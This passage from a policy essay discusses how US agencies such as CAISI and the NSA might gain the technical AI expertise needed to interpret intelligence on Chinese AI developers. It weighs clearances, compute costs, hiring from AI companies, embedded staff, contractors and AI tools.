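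Work on intercepted material also requires a security clearance. A top-secret clearance can take many months, and technical knowledge goes out of date in the meantime. During an eight-month wait, Chinese developers might match the best models that were public when an engineer applied. Agencies also generally require American citizenship, which rules out many researchers who earned their first degrees in China, including some who would be unusually good at reading a Chinese training log.

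Experts also need computing power to test a claim. To check whether a method described in a stolen memo works, they might train several small models with it and several without. Under IFP's formula, even the $84 million centre would spend only about $5.7 million a year on computing. That is enough to rent around 310 H800 chips year-round at the price MiniMax paid, compared with roughly 10,000 for MiniMax's research. The centre could run many tests of finished models but could not reproduce a frontier developer's experiments. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, though it shares them with other researchers.

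### Hiring from developers

The most direct remedy is to hire people who have trained frontier models. Ten senior researchers at twice IFP's average cost would come to $7 million a year, which is small for an intelligence agency but almost half of CAISI's 2026 funding.

Recruits from AI developers would bring conflicts of interest. A former Anthropic engineer who still owned shares in the company could gain if she exaggerated the danger of a Chinese competitor. US federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Even without shares, she might hope to return to Anthropic. An agency could have her explain how training works and leave the final judgement about the competitor to colleagues who never worked at Anthropic.

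Past employment can also cause political trouble. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Whatever the reason, a researcher considering a government job could reasonably fear losing it within a week.

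FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a government-funded laboratory run by a private operator. Such laboratories can usually pay more and hire faster than the civil service, but their staff would still need clearances to read secret intelligence.

### Placing staff inside companies

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants CAISI to station its own employees at frontier developers to learn about major research projects, how each company uses its unreleased models and how seriously it takes risks. These employees would work for the government, unlike the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Stationing two people at each of six companies would cost about $4.2 million a year at IFP's rate.

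The arrangement would also train officials. An official who had watched engineers rescue a large training run would understand loss spikes far better than one who had only read about them. When she returned to CAISI, she could share that understanding with intelligence analysts without revealing the company's secrets.

A company could still keep her away from its most sensitive projects. She might also come to sympathise with the people she worked beside, or want a job at the company. CAISI could limit this by moving staff between companies every six months, but they would then learn less about each one, and companies would worry about visitors who had just left a competitor.

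### Private specialists and AI tools

Contracting private AI specialists, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) also recommends, is quicker than hiring staff. IFP's budget for CAISI implies about $7 million a year for outside expertise. Many suitable specialists also work for developers, so an agency would need to know who else was paying them.

An agency can put some technical questions to contractors who have no security clearance. For example, it could remove the names from the invented memo and ask only whether 4,000 chips could process 20 trillion tokens in 16 days. This would usually protect the source, but a contractor who received several such questions might work out which developer the agency was watching. An analyst also has to recognise that a number is suspicious before she can ask about it.

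AI models can help with that, because she could give one the whole memo on a classified network. Current models could easily do the calculations above and explain "pass@4". This is the cheapest remedy, at the price of a software licence, and it would probably prevent the generalist's worst mistakes. A model is less likely to help with a training trick that developers have never published. It may also give a confident answer when the memo lacks the necessary facts, so the agency would still need a few experts to check its work.

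IFP notes that expert judgement matters even when CAISI has the model itself. Evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, tried every possible answer or failed because the question was wrong. AI tools can pick out suspicious passages, but a human expert should check a sample of the rest.

### Expertise outsiders cannot see

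The NSA may understand AI much better than is publicly known. It employs many mathematicians, and code-breaking agencies have hidden major discoveries before. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, several years before academics published the idea. GCHQ did not acknowledge this until 1997. The NSA also knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, well over a decade before academics described it around 1990.

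The NSA's hackers are also better placed than most AI researchers to judge how dangerous a model is. They know how real networks differ from test ones and which steps of an attack take the most time. The Institute for Progress wants the NSA to share data with CAISI on how much AI improves the NSA's code-breaking, which assumes the agency already uses AI for this.

But the skills may not transfer fully to AI training. A small group of mathematicians could discover a new cipher with little equipment, whereas engineers learn to train frontier models by running thousands of chips and seeing what goes wrong. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has trained a model near the frontier. Its mathematicians could quickly learn the arithmetic in the invented memo, but they would find it harder to tell whether a developer's new method would still work on a model ten times larger, unless they had help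 from people who had tried.

The hidden-expertise argument is therefore strongest for hacking and weaker for forecasting a developer's progress. It also offers little evidence about whether the experts' findings influence decisions. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export control took it offline. But senior officials and business leaders with access to the president fought over that decision, and the tests apparently had little effect on it. An NSA mathematician's correct interpretation of a Chinese memo could have just as little effect.
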